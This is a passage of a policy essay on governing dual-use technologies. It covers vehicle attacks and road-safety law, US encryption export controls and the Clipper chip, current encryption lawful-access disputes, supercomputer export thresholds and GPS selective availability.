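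Many of these deaths involve behaviour that the law already forbids. In 2023 NHTSA counted 12,429 deaths in crashes where at least one driver was over the 0.08% blood alcohol limit, about 30% of the total. More than half of the dead were the drunk drivers. Speeding contributed to a similar share of deaths, and the two groups overlap because drunk drivers often speed.

Many people also drive without a valid licence, even though states require one. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, found that about 18% of fatal American crashes in 2007–2009 involved a driver whose licence was missing, suspended or otherwise invalid. That figure is old, and it doesn't show that the lack of a valid licence caused the crashes, since some of these drivers may have been blameless.

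So the separation works in the sense that the public tolerates the result. Americans accept about a hundred road deaths a day, many of them caused by lawbreaking, and very few propose rationing cars. Regulators could reduce misuse further by requiring equipment that stops drivers from breaking the rules. DW's *Trucks as weapons* (2016) reports that tourist buses and lorries carrying dangerous goods often have alcohol locks, which keep the engine from starting until the driver passes a breath test. In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to write a standard for technology in new cars that would detect impaired drivers and limit their driving. Such a standard would shift some enforcement from the state police to manufacturers.

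### Deliberate attacks

Traffic law was written for misuses like speeding and drunk driving, not for deliberately driving into a crowd. A car used in such an attack is still only moving along the ground, which is consistent with the claim that cars do one kind of thing. But this doesn't help the police much, because an attacker's journey looks like anyone else's until the last few seconds.

Licensing did not stop two well-known vehicle attacks, because a driving test checks whether someone can handle a vehicle, and both attackers could. In Nice in July 2016, a delivery driver hired a 19-tonne lorry and drove it through crowds on the seafront, killing 86 people. In New Orleans on 1 January 2025, a man killed 14 people on Bourbon Street with a pickup truck he had rented through an app.

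Anis Amri, who attacked a Christmas market in Berlin in December 2016, stole his lorry rather than renting one. According to Jost's *Abschlussbericht des Sonderbeauftragten*, the final report of a special commissioner on the case, Amri overpowered and shot the lorry's Polish driver, then drove it into the market and killed eleven more people. DW notes that anyone with the key can start and drive a truck. Manufacturers could add a fingerprint or eye scan, but such devices had not found a market.

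Watching suspects has not been reliable either. Officials at Germany's national counter-terrorism centre discussed Amri 13 times in 2016, according to Ullrich's account of the parliamentary inquiry, *Der Anschlag am Berliner Breitscheidplatz* (2021). They had classed him as a threat, then decided he was less dangerous because he had started dealing drugs. In July 2026 a van hit people at Berlin's Pride festival, killing one and injuring at least 16 by the first count. The police quickly named a suspect they already knew for his links to extremists, according to Arab News' *Van slams into crowd at Berlin festival, killing 1 and injuring 16* (2026).

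Barriers avoid the need to pick out the attacker. The security blog flyingpenguin (2026) argued after the Pride attack that prediction can't work when a handful of attackers a year hide among fifty million vehicles, while a closed access road stops every vehicle. It counts seven attacks in Germany since December 2016 and blames each on a perimeter failure, such as an unprotected side or a gap in the barriers. The logic is sound, but the list includes only attacks that got through, so it can't show how often barriers work.

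Some better evidence comes from New York, where steel bollards in Times Square stopped a car in May 2017 after its driver had sped along the pavement, killing one person and injuring about twenty. Barriers are much less effective when they have gaps. In New Orleans, the city had removed old bollards and was replacing them when the attacker drove onto the pavement around a police car. Reuters reported that the replacements could withstand impacts of only about 10 miles an hour. In Magdeburg in December 2024, a driver reached a Christmas market through a route left open for ambulances. A city also can't close every street, so barriers mostly protect crowds in places where somebody has planned for them.

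### The brakes of the Berlin lorry

Automatic emergency brakes may have made the Berlin attack less deadly. European rules required them on new lorries, mainly to prevent motorway collisions. The system measures the distance to the vehicle in front and warns the driver if it gets too short. If the driver doesn't react, the system brakes, to a standstill if necessary.

German news organisations reported within days that this system had stopped the lorry. FOX61 reported that Scania, the manufacturer, had confirmed to CNN that the lorry had automatic braking. The minutes of a committee of the city's parliament (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll InnSichO 18/10*, 2017) record that the lorry entered the market at about 49 km/h and stopped after 60 to 80 metres. Ullrich also writes that the death toll might have been higher without the automatic brake.

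The distance is consistent with the brakes reacting late. At 49 km/h, or 13.6 m/s, a lorry decelerating at 5 m/s² needs 13.6² / (2 × 5), or about 18 metres, to stop. If Amri held his speed until the brakes came on, the lorry travelled about 40 to 60 metres before braking hard. This agrees with the news reports that the system responded to an impact, not to the people ahead. But the calculation can't exclude other causes, since the lorry was also driving through wooden stalls.

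It is less clear why Amri didn't override the system. According to DW, pressing the accelerator is usually enough, but the driver can't override the brakes once the sensors detect a collision. Ullrich says the system also steered the lorry out of the market, which is hard to reconcile with a device that only brakes. The brake probably stopped the lorry, but it can't be relied on to stop an attacker.

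The Independent reports that the older lorry used in Nice had no automatic braking system, and attributes the much higher death toll there than in Berlin to its absence. Automatic braking may explain part of the difference, but we can't tell how much from two such different attacks. The Nice attack lasted at least five minutes on a long, open promenade, while the Berlin attack lasted seconds in a cramped market.

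A German petitioner wanted to turn such systems into a deliberate safeguard, with new cars that would recognise people, stop when they hit someone and stay immobilised for an hour. The Bundestag (2025), Germany's federal parliament, rejected the petition in November 2025. International road-traffic rules require that a driver can override the brakes, since a false alarm might otherwise leave a car stranded on a level crossing. Existing sensors also can't determine with certainty whether a car is about to hit a person or an object. A rule built into the car would therefore have to rely on poorer information than a police officer has at the roadside.

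### Visible use, a known driver and limited harm

Traffic law can govern drivers without restricting the car itself because other people can see most misuse and find the person responsible. This would not work nearly as well if people drove in private or could drive from another country. Driverless cars already make the arrangement harder to apply. NHTSA's list of state duties refers to licensing "(human) drivers", and a driverless car has nobody for the police to breathalyse or fine. A 2024 California law lets officers who see a driverless car break a traffic rule send a notice to its manufacturer. The manufacturer then answers for both the car's engineering and its driving, which the 1966 division kept separate.

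Punishment also deters only people who care what happens afterwards. The attackers in Nice and New Orleans died in shoot-outs with the police, and a number plate would not have discouraged them. The vehicle itself limits the damage in such cases. Even the attack in Nice, among the deadliest with a vehicle, killed fewer people than die on American roads on an average day. As with kitchen knives, the harm one person can do with a vehicle is limited enough for societies to rely on punishment.

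The law is stricter when a single vehicle could do much more damage. In the United States, a driver needs a special licence endorsement to carry a lorryload of explosives or toxic gas, and the federal government runs a security check on the applicant first. The lorry may be an ordinary one, but its load is too dangerous to wait for a crash before vetting the driver.

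## Cryptography and the US export controls

An encrypted message looks like random data to everyone without the key, so police cannot spot criminal use of encryption the way they can spot a speeding car from the roadside. In the 1990s the United States tried to control who could use strong encryption by restricting the software and hardware. It dropped most of these restrictions in 2000. Since then the police have mostly had to work around encryption rather than prevent people from having it.

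### Ciphers and keys

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In one of the oldest, the key is a number from 1 to 25, and the sender moves each letter that many places along the alphabet. With a key of 3, BANK becomes EDQN. An eavesdropper who knows the method but not the key can try all 25 possibilities.

Modern ciphers work on bits, the ones and zeros in which computers store data, and their keys are also strings of bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. Designers usually publish the procedure and keep only the key secret, because a cipher is easier to trust when experts have tried and failed to break it. If the cipher has no other weakness, an eavesdropper must try one key after another.

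In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second. It took 56 hours to find a key for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the 56-bit cipher that the US government had adopted in 1977. At that speed, trying every possible key would take these times:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
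|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 430,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

The person using a 128-bit key barely notices the difference from a 40-bit key, but the 88 extra bits give an attacker 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, times as many keys to try. Even a machine a billion times faster would need 120 billion years.

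A cipher does the same arithmetic on the bits of a bank's payment instruction, a dissident's letter and a drug dealer's order. The calculation doesn't depend on who is using the cipher or why, so an engineer can't weaken it for the dealer alone. An eavesdropper may still see who is communicating with whom, but can't tell criminal messages from innocent ones by looking at the encrypted text.

### Arms licences and 40-bit software

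American law allowed people to make and sell strong encryption within the country but restricted its export. As Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, the government classed encryption as a munition, under the same laws as rocket launchers, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Even offering a free program for download required one. Software companies wanted to sell the same product everywhere, so the export rules also discouraged them from building strong encryption into the products they sold to Americans.

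From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export certain ciphers if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, therefore produced an American edition and an international one. Both used 128-bit keys, but the international edition sent 88 of the bits unencrypted, so an eavesdropper had to guess only 40. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, found one of these keys in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit cipher in three and a half hours.

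The government also tried to favour trustworthy users. From 1997, some international browsers included full 128-bit encryption that switched on only when they connected to a bank or another approved site with a special certificate. This was close to a rule about use, since the same program protected banking strongly and almost everything else weakly. But the restriction was enforced by software on the customer's own computer, and an Australian programmer soon released Fortify, a free program that unlocked Netscape's 128-bit encryption for other sites.

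### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed strong encryption that the police could still decrypt. The plan was a response to a device AT&T had announced in 1992, which encrypted phone calls with DES. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, hurriedly designed an alternative. The government persuaded AT&T to adopt the NSA's design and agreed to buy many of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each.

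The alternative was the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls with a secret 80-bit cipher called Skipjack. Each chip had a permanent "unit key". Two federal agencies each held one share of a copy, and neither could decrypt anything with its share alone. For each call, the two phones agreed on a temporary session key. The chip then sent a 128-bit "Law Enforcement Access Field" containing its serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), which the receiving chip used to check that the field was valid. The sending chip encrypted the whole field with a key that all the chips shared.

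Police with a warrant would record the call and decrypt the field to read the serial number. They would give this number to the two agencies, which would return their shares of the unit key. Police would then combine the shares, use the unit key to recover the session key, and decrypt the call. To stop people from leaving the field out, a receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a valid field.

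Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested this protection on a prototype card from the NSA and described its weakness in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994). The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key or serial number, so it could check the field only by its checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. A random 128-bit string therefore had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A cheat could test random strings on their own chip until one passed, then send that one. The receiving chip would accept the call, but police who decrypted the field would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key.

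A single encryption operation on the card took about 38 milliseconds. If testing a string took about as long, 65,536 attempts would take around 41 minutes. That is a long wait before a telephone call but no great obstacle for email or stored files. Two people who both wanted to cheat could skip the search by having the receiver's chip generate a field and feed it back to itself, so that nothing useful to the police was sent over the line.

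NIST (1994), the US government's standards agency, replied that key escrow had met its basic objective of secure communications that still allowed lawful wiretaps. This is a fair answer to Blaze's attack, since most criminals with a Clipper phone would not have bothered to forge a field, and Blaze proposed ways to make forgery harder. But NIST also stressed that the system was voluntary, which was a bigger problem than the checksum because anyone with something to hide could choose a product that the government had not announced it could decrypt. AT&T was the only company that ever built a full product around the chip. By 1998 the government had abandoned Clipper, and the NSA published Skipjack.

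### PGP, printed code and the courts

In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators looked into whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition for about three years, then closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

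The export rules restricted software on a disk but not in a printed book. In 1995 MIT Press published the source code of PGP, a strong encryption program, as a book that a reader abroad could scan back into a computer. Zimmermann's company used the same method for a later version. More than 70 volunteers in Europe spent over 1,000 hours scanning the pages and correcting the errors, which gave them a copy of the program that had left the United States legally.

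In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with the source code of several ciphers printed in the back. The department replied in writing that the book was outside its control, but it classified a floppy disk containing the same code as a munition. Karn sued, lost in 1996, and appealed, but the rules changed before the appeal was resolved.

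Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written Snuffle, a short program that turned a hash function into a cipher. The export rules did not restrict hash functions, which condense data into a short fingerprint. The State Department told Bernstein he needed a licence to publish Snuffle. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeal court ruled two to one that the licensing system unconstitutionally restrained that speech. The appeal court then withdrew its decision so that a larger panel could hear the case.

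Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the export controls because he wanted to put encryption programs on a course website. A judge ruled against him in 1998, considering such code more a working device than an expression of ideas. In April 2000 an appeals court held that the First Amendment does protect source code, and sent the case back because the government had since relaxed its rules. The courts never finally decided whether the export controls were constitutional. They also left open how far the same protection might extend to things like AI model weights, which people can't read as they read code.

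Meanwhile, surveys suggested that the controls were becoming less useful. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 about eighteen months earlier. At least 167 of them used strong ciphers. The count didn't measure the products' quality or how widely they were used, but a careful criminal needed only one good program. Schneier and colleagues repeated the survey in 2016 and found 546 foreign products, about two-thirds of the world total.

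The government retreated in stages. In 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, and offered licences for 56-bit products to companies that promised to build in a way to recover keys. In January 2000 it let companies sell ordinary retail products with keys of any length to almost every country after a single review. Programmers could publish source code online if they notified the government. A few embargoed countries remained off limits. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, describe the outcome as the liberalisation of strong encryption, although Washington has since returned to licensing software-based technology, this time hosted AI models, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?*

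Although the controls did not keep strong encryption from people who went looking for it, they helped keep it out of the products that most people used. This made eavesdropping easier for intelligence agencies for years, since most people, including most criminals, never change the default settings. But it also harmed users' security. Blaze points out that engineers were building the foundations of the web in the same years, and that users have lived with the resulting level of security ever since.

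### Export-grade keys in 2015

Some of the harm from the export controls emerged fifteen years after they were relaxed. Before a browser and a website can use a cipher, they have to agree on a key, using a different kind of mathematics from the cipher itself. An attacker breaks this step by solving a hard problem, such as finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a larger one, rather than by guessing keys. The numbers therefore have to be much longer than cipher keys, and the export versions' limit of 512 bits is far too short. Many websites still supported those versions, which they had kept so that foreign browsers could connect.

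In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK. The attacker sits between a browser and a website, for example on a shared wireless network, and changes the browser's opening message into a request for export-grade encryption. The website replies with a 512-bit key. Because of a programming error, several browsers, including Apple's Safari, accepted this key although they had requested a strong one. The attacker could break the key in about seven and a half hours with roughly $100 of rented computing, and many websites used the same key for long periods. At the time, 36.7% of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted export-grade requests, including the server for the NSA's public website.

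Logjam, published two months later, used a similar trick against Diffie–Hellman, another way of agreeing on a key. It exploited a flaw in the web's encryption protocol, so browsers without the FREAK error were vulnerable too. About 8.4% of the million most popular websites were open to it. Diffie–Hellman relies on a large prime number that many sites can share, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

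There is no public evidence that criminals used either attack, and software makers fixed the flaws fairly quickly. But for years, a rule meant to make foreigners easier to spy on had also exposed Americans to attack by anyone who had a hundred dollars and could intercept their internet traffic.

### What replaced the controls

After 2000, people who worked on ciphers no longer had much reason to ask who would use them. NIST had already invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a replacement for DES. It accepted 15 candidates in 1998, and the competitors spent two years publicly trying to break one another's designs. The winning design came from two Belgians, which would have been hard to reconcile with treating encryption as an American secret. It became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001, with keys of at least 128 bits. Accredited laboratories test products that use AES, and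 the same cipher now protects both classified American documents and ordinary chat messages.

Police look for places where a message is not encrypted. It has to be readable on the sender's and the receiver's devices, so a seized phone or laptop can give police the messages they would have sought from a wiretap. When the FBI arrested Ross Ulbricht, who ran the Silk Road drug market, in a San Francisco library in 2013, agents grabbed his laptop while he was logged in. In 2020, French and Dutch police infected the phones of EncroChat, an encrypted service popular with criminals, with software that copied messages before they were encrypted. By mid-2023 Europol, the EU's police agency, had counted 6,558 arrests from the operation.

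Police can also still use informants and other methods that do not require a weaker cipher. One informant helped the FBI develop and distribute Anom, a supposedly secure phone that secretly copied every message to the police. About 12,000 of the phones were in use by the time the operation ended in 2021, and police made more than 800 arrests. Service providers can hand over account records and anything they store unencrypted. In Britain, a suspect who refuses a lawful demand for a key can go to prison for up to two years, or five in cases involving national security or child abuse.

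Most of these methods require a suspect. An officer can get a warrant for a particular phone but can't use it to discover which of a million phones to search. The methods are also expensive, so police use the more elaborate ones on only a small share of offenders. Civil-liberties lawyers see these limits as a desirable restraint, while detectives trying to get into a locked phone see them as the main problem.

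### A failure of separation, or its price

With the export controls, the US government tried to govern the use of cryptography by weakening it, and mostly failed. The controls made law-abiding users less safe, while determined criminals could get stronger cryptography for free. If governing use separately from safety requires a government to be able to decide who gets the technology, then cryptography clearly could not be governed that way.

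That definition seems too strict, since kitchen knives would fail it too. Cryptographers now make ciphers as strong as they can for every user, and legislators punish fraud, terrorism and drug dealing whether or not the offender used a cipher. This division of labour is about as complete as it could be. The government achieved it by giving up control of access to ciphers, which it had never really had outside the products of large companies.

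The bargain is tolerable largely because encryption is usually used to hide evidence of a crime, not to commit one. A drug dealer with a perfect cipher still has to deliver the drugs and do something with the money, and each step can leave witnesses or records. Ransomware is an exception, because criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key. People who trade images of child sexual abuse can also commit much of the offence inside an encrypted conversation, which leaves police fewer other places to look. This is one reason the current European argument is about those images.

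### The lawful-access dispute in 2026

Many officials have never accepted the settlement of 2000. They want "lawful access", meaning that providers should be able to produce readable messages when a judge or another authority orders it. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a British government spokesperson as saying that a judge can already authorise access to a criminal's home, parcels or car and "the online world is no different". The volume of digital evidence adds to the pressure. A blog post by Austria's computer-emergency team, CERT.at (2025), quotes an official European estimate that 85% of criminal investigations now rely on electronic evidence.

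The main objection is technical. If a provider can open everyone's messages for the police, a thief, a corrupt employee or a foreign intelligence service may find a way to use the same mechanism. In 2015, for example, Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, discovered that an intruder had altered its firewalls. The firewalls relied on a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted and that cryptographers had long suspected of containing a back door. By changing one number, the intruder had in effect taken over the suspected back door. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers inside telephone networks had copied information that the police had requested under court orders.

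Defenders of police access to encrypted messages reply that critics exaggerate how easily criminals would escape it. According to Martin, technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew such a scheme existed. The evidence is mixed, since many EncroChat users did switch after police broke into it, but some of them moved to Anom, which the FBI secretly ran. The comparison with searching a house is weaker than it sounds, because a search warrant lets the police force one door, whereas a general access requirement obliges the builder to fit every house with a door the police can open.

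#### Britain and Apple

The British dispute is over Advanced Data Protection, an optional Apple feature that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud storage on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read the data even if a court orders it to. The British government gave Apple a "technical capability notice", an order to maintain the ability to help investigators. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain, according to Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026). American politicians objected, and President Trump compared the demand to something you hear about with China. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain then limited its demand to British users, and that Apple is challenging the narrower version too.

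For almost two years ministers would not confirm that any notice existed. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such cases, confirmed it on 19 November 2026 in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), which also involved the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty. The judges did not rule on whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing on that question is expected in the first half of 2027. Two days after the judgment, people outside Britain could still turn the feature on, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). A British user's backups are therefore less secure than a French user's, much as Netscape's users abroad once had weaker encryption than its American users.

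#### The European Union

The European Commission's proposal of May 2022 against child sexual abuse, which its opponents call "Chat Control", would have applied even to end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and receiver can read. It relied on client-side scanning, in which software checks pictures or text on the user's own device before encrypting them. This leaves the encryption intact but exposes the message to the scanner. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that security researchers argued in 2021 that this amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, answers that matching known images works and protects privacy. Both could be right about a scanner that looks only for known images, but part of the researchers' worry is that a government could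 later have it look for something else.

The European Parliament rejected scanning encrypted messages, and after years of negotiation the member states did too, as Rudl (2026) writes in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. Negotiators have provisionally left these messages out of the proposed law. They are still arguing about unencrypted messages, which providers may scan voluntarily under a temporary regulation that runs until 3 April 2028. At least nine governments want to let providers search for known and new images of child sexual abuse and for adults who approach children for sex. Parliament's negotiators want to limit searches to known material and particular users, with a judge's approval. The next round of talks is due on 8 December 2026.

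In a plan for police access to data, the European Commission (2025) promised a "Technology Roadmap" for 2026 to identify ways for police to read encrypted data lawfully without harming cybersecurity or fundamental rights. CERT.at sympathises with the police's frustration but says that parts of the plan conflict with the core principles of computer security. Clipper's designers also wanted a system secure against everyone except the police, and three decades of research since then have not produced one that most cryptographers would accept.

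The British order and the European proposals both work through companies because companies are the closest thing cryptography has to a chokepoint. Apple and WhatsApp each serve an enormous number of people who will never install anything else, so a rule that binds these companies changes what most of the public uses. But neither the order nor the proposals reach someone who encrypts a file with free software before uploading it.

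## Supercomputers and satellite navigation

While the American government was losing control of encryption, it was also restricting supercomputers and the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose satellites the US military operated. Nobody could copy either technology over the internet. Both had a chokepoint and a wide range of uses.

### Supercomputers in the Cold War

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to restrict what they sold to the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed explicit approval to export nearly any computer to a communist country. In *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study for the US government, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart report few cases in which a hostile country secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer during the Cold War.

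Japanese companies began to compete in the early 1980s, so in 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their exports. At first they kept a list of the ten or so most powerful machines. For riskier sales they could require safeguards at the buyer's site, such as watching the computer around the clock, checking records of what it had run, or limiting who could use it. This was use governance in the strict sense, because the machine could run almost any program but the buyer was allowed to run only some of them. It was practical because there were few machines to watch.

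The safeguards also gave buyers a reason to find alternatives. India's weather bureau got an American Cray supercomputer in 1986, but the conditions kept other Indian scientists from using it. Indian engineers, who also disliked the price of foreign machines, built their own from commercially available chips. In 1992 they introduced the Param 8600, which could combine 64 processors.

### Licences and thresholds

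In 1991 the United States and Japan replaced their list of machines with a performance threshold. A computer counted as a supercomputer if it was rated at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) or more. The rating estimated how fast a computer's hardware could do arithmetic, adjusted for the length of the numbers it handled. It did not depend on the software or the purpose of the calculation.

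From January 1996, American rules sorted countries into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan | Never |
| 2 | Much of Latin America, Africa and Asia | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | Russia, China, India, Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers; from 2,000 for military or weapons-related buyers |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya | Exports essentially prohibited |

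These limits didn't last long. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a history written for Congress, traces most of the later increases. The table below gives the supercomputer threshold for 1991 and 1994, then the licensing threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3.

| Year | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
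| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 (February) | 20,000 |
| 2000 (August) | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose nearly a thousandfold in eleven years, doubling about every 13 months. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 rules would have required a licence to sell many of them to a Russian office.

Officials often based these limits on the computers about to go on general sale. In August 2000, for instance, they expected computers with eight processors and a rating of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, so they set the limit at 28,000. This approach kept the rules enforceable, but the limits had little to do with how much computing power a weapons designer needed.

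### The controllability test

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart wanted a better way to choose the threshold. They argued that export controls on supercomputers made sense only if important military problems required such machines, hostile countries had the skills to work on those problems, and governments could track the machines.

Controllability, meaning governments' ability to keep track of computers, depended on several features of a computer and its market. Small machines are harder to track because they are easier to move. A maker can easily keep track of a dozen machines, but companies' estimates of the number at which tracking became difficult ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Sales through dealers make tracking harder because no single company follows the machine from factory to user. Low prices widen the market, and old machines get resold. Goodman and colleagues therefore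 treated a widely sold model as uncontrollable about two years after its launch.

Easy upgrades were a particular problem. Silicon Graphics had sold several thousand Challenge computers, which held up to 36 processors each. A customer could buy a small version for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, then add processors without the maker's help until the machine matched a version that cost over a million.

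The test gave a range for the threshold. The lower bound was the performance of the most powerful uncontrollable computer, which they put at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by 1996 or 1997 and more than 16,000 by the end of the decade. The upper bound came from the military uses that needed slightly more power than the lower bound. One group of research uses began at around 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of operational uses, including defence against anti-ship missiles, began at around 10,000.

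The lower bound rises as ordinary computers improve, while the computing power needed for a given calculation tends to fall as programmers find better methods. Eventually a computer whose export can't be controlled can do the calculation, and export restrictions no longer prevent it. The policy can therefore last only if new military uses keep appearing that need even more computing power.

The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, criticised the study in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998). It said the study offered no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and no estimate of what tracking them would cost. GAO also found that countries such as Russia and China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from other suppliers without restrictions.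 These were fair criticisms of the 1995 estimates, but the study was right about the direction of the market. By August 2000 a single mass-market processor was rated at 3,000–4,000 MTOPS.

In 1998, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer repeated the exercise in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker than before, because they found few military uses that clearly met all three conditions.

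### Clusters of ordinary computers

A buyer who couldn't get a supercomputer could connect many ordinary computers into a cluster and divide a calculation among them. Each computer fell below the threshold, so none needed a licence. The parts were on general sale, and some of the software that coordinated them was free on the internet.

GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that people had already built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. It concluded that the controls were ineffective because they applied to individual machines. Government and industry experts also told GAO that MTOPS was an outdated measure because it depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out how fast data moved between the parts of a computer. Experts meeting in 1997 had found that real performance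 could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

A cluster was still a poor substitute for a supercomputer on some problems. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues estimated that the networks connecting clusters were 10 to 100 times worse than the internal connections of more tightly integrated machines. This matters a great deal in weather forecasting, because the calculation for each patch of sky repeatedly needs results from the patches around it, but hardly at all in image analysis, where each computer can work on its own picture. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that running clusters was harder than building them.

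Software was another obstacle. Goodman, Levin and colleagues point out in *High-Performance Computing* (1994) that Intel had spent hundreds of person-years on the software for its parallel computers, and that the hardware was nearly useless without it. So even in 2000, the export controls probably still delayed some buyers and limited the performance they could get. But the controls could no longer keep a large amount of computing power from a country with competent programmers.

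GAO collected twelve ideas for improving the system, most of which did not address clusters, and recommended that a panel of experts study the problem. The Commerce and Defense Departments replied that they were already reviewing it, but when GAO asked for evidence, they gave none. A month later President Clinton raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS. He said he would prefer to end the controls, but he kept them because a 1997 law required them. In 2005 CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, adopted a new measure to replace MTOPS. The US government has since returned to performance thresholds for AI chips.

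### Civilian buyers and weapons laboratories

The 1996 rules for tier 3 depended on telling civilian buyers from military ones, and left this mostly to exporters. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. Exporters were badly placed to judge who was a military buyer. In China, for example, many state-owned companies had close ties to the army, and GAO noted that only the US government had some of the information needed to identify them.

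Some computers soon reached weapons researchers. After the United States refused several exports for nuclear-related work, Russia obtained 16 IBM computers anyway and installed them at Sarov, where Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to breaking export law and was fined $8.5 million. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, Russia eventually agreed to move the computers to a commercial centre in the same town. A Sun Microsystems computer also went without a licence to a military research institute in Changsha, China, and was returned in 1997.

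An inspector visiting after delivery could confirm that a computer was where the exporter said it was, but not what its owner had been calculating. Officials told GAO that even remote monitoring could not distinguish one use from another. The government dropped the separate limits for civilian and military buyers in August 2000.

It is also unclear how much the controls slowed nuclear weapons programmes. The Department of Energy concluded in 1998 that a new nuclear state could design simple weapons on personal computers. Powerful computers would help China most, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests, because it already had test data for its simulations. The thresholds could delay some buyers, but after the Cold War they did very little to separate good uses from bad ones.

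### The degraded GPS signal

A GPS receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites. The signals travel at the speed of light, so a timing error of a third of a microsecond changes the measured distance to a satellite by about 100 metres.

In 1990 the US military began introducing such errors on purpose, a practice called selective availability. Leick explains in *SA Discontinued* that the operators varied the satellites' clocks and altered the orbit data that the satellites broadcast. Military receivers had secret keys that let them remove the errors, while civilian receivers were accurate only to about 100 metres.

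Selective availability separated users by whether they had a key, regardless of what they were doing. An ambulance driver and an enemy gunner got the same poor signal. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the American military had too few of its own receivers and had to use civilian ones, so it temporarily turned selective availability off.

Civilian users found a way around the errors without breaking the military's encryption. In differential GPS, a reference station sits at a precisely surveyed point. Suppose the station is 21,000,000 metres from a satellite, but the signal indicates 21,000,070. The station broadcasts a correction of −70 metres for that satellite, and nearby receivers subtract 70 metres from their own measurements. This works because the false clock and orbit data affect everyone in the area almost equally. The correction also removes much of the error that the atmosphere causes.

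The US Coast Guard ran a network of these stations for ships, so one part of the government was correcting errors that another part had introduced. *Selective Availability*, a US government web page, gives the network's accuracy as 1–3 metres. The basic civilian signal was accurate only to about 10–20 metres even after the deliberate errors ended. An adversary who could receive such corrections, or set up its own station, therefore lost little from selective availability. The policy mostly harmed ordinary users who were out of range of a station or lacked the extra equipment.

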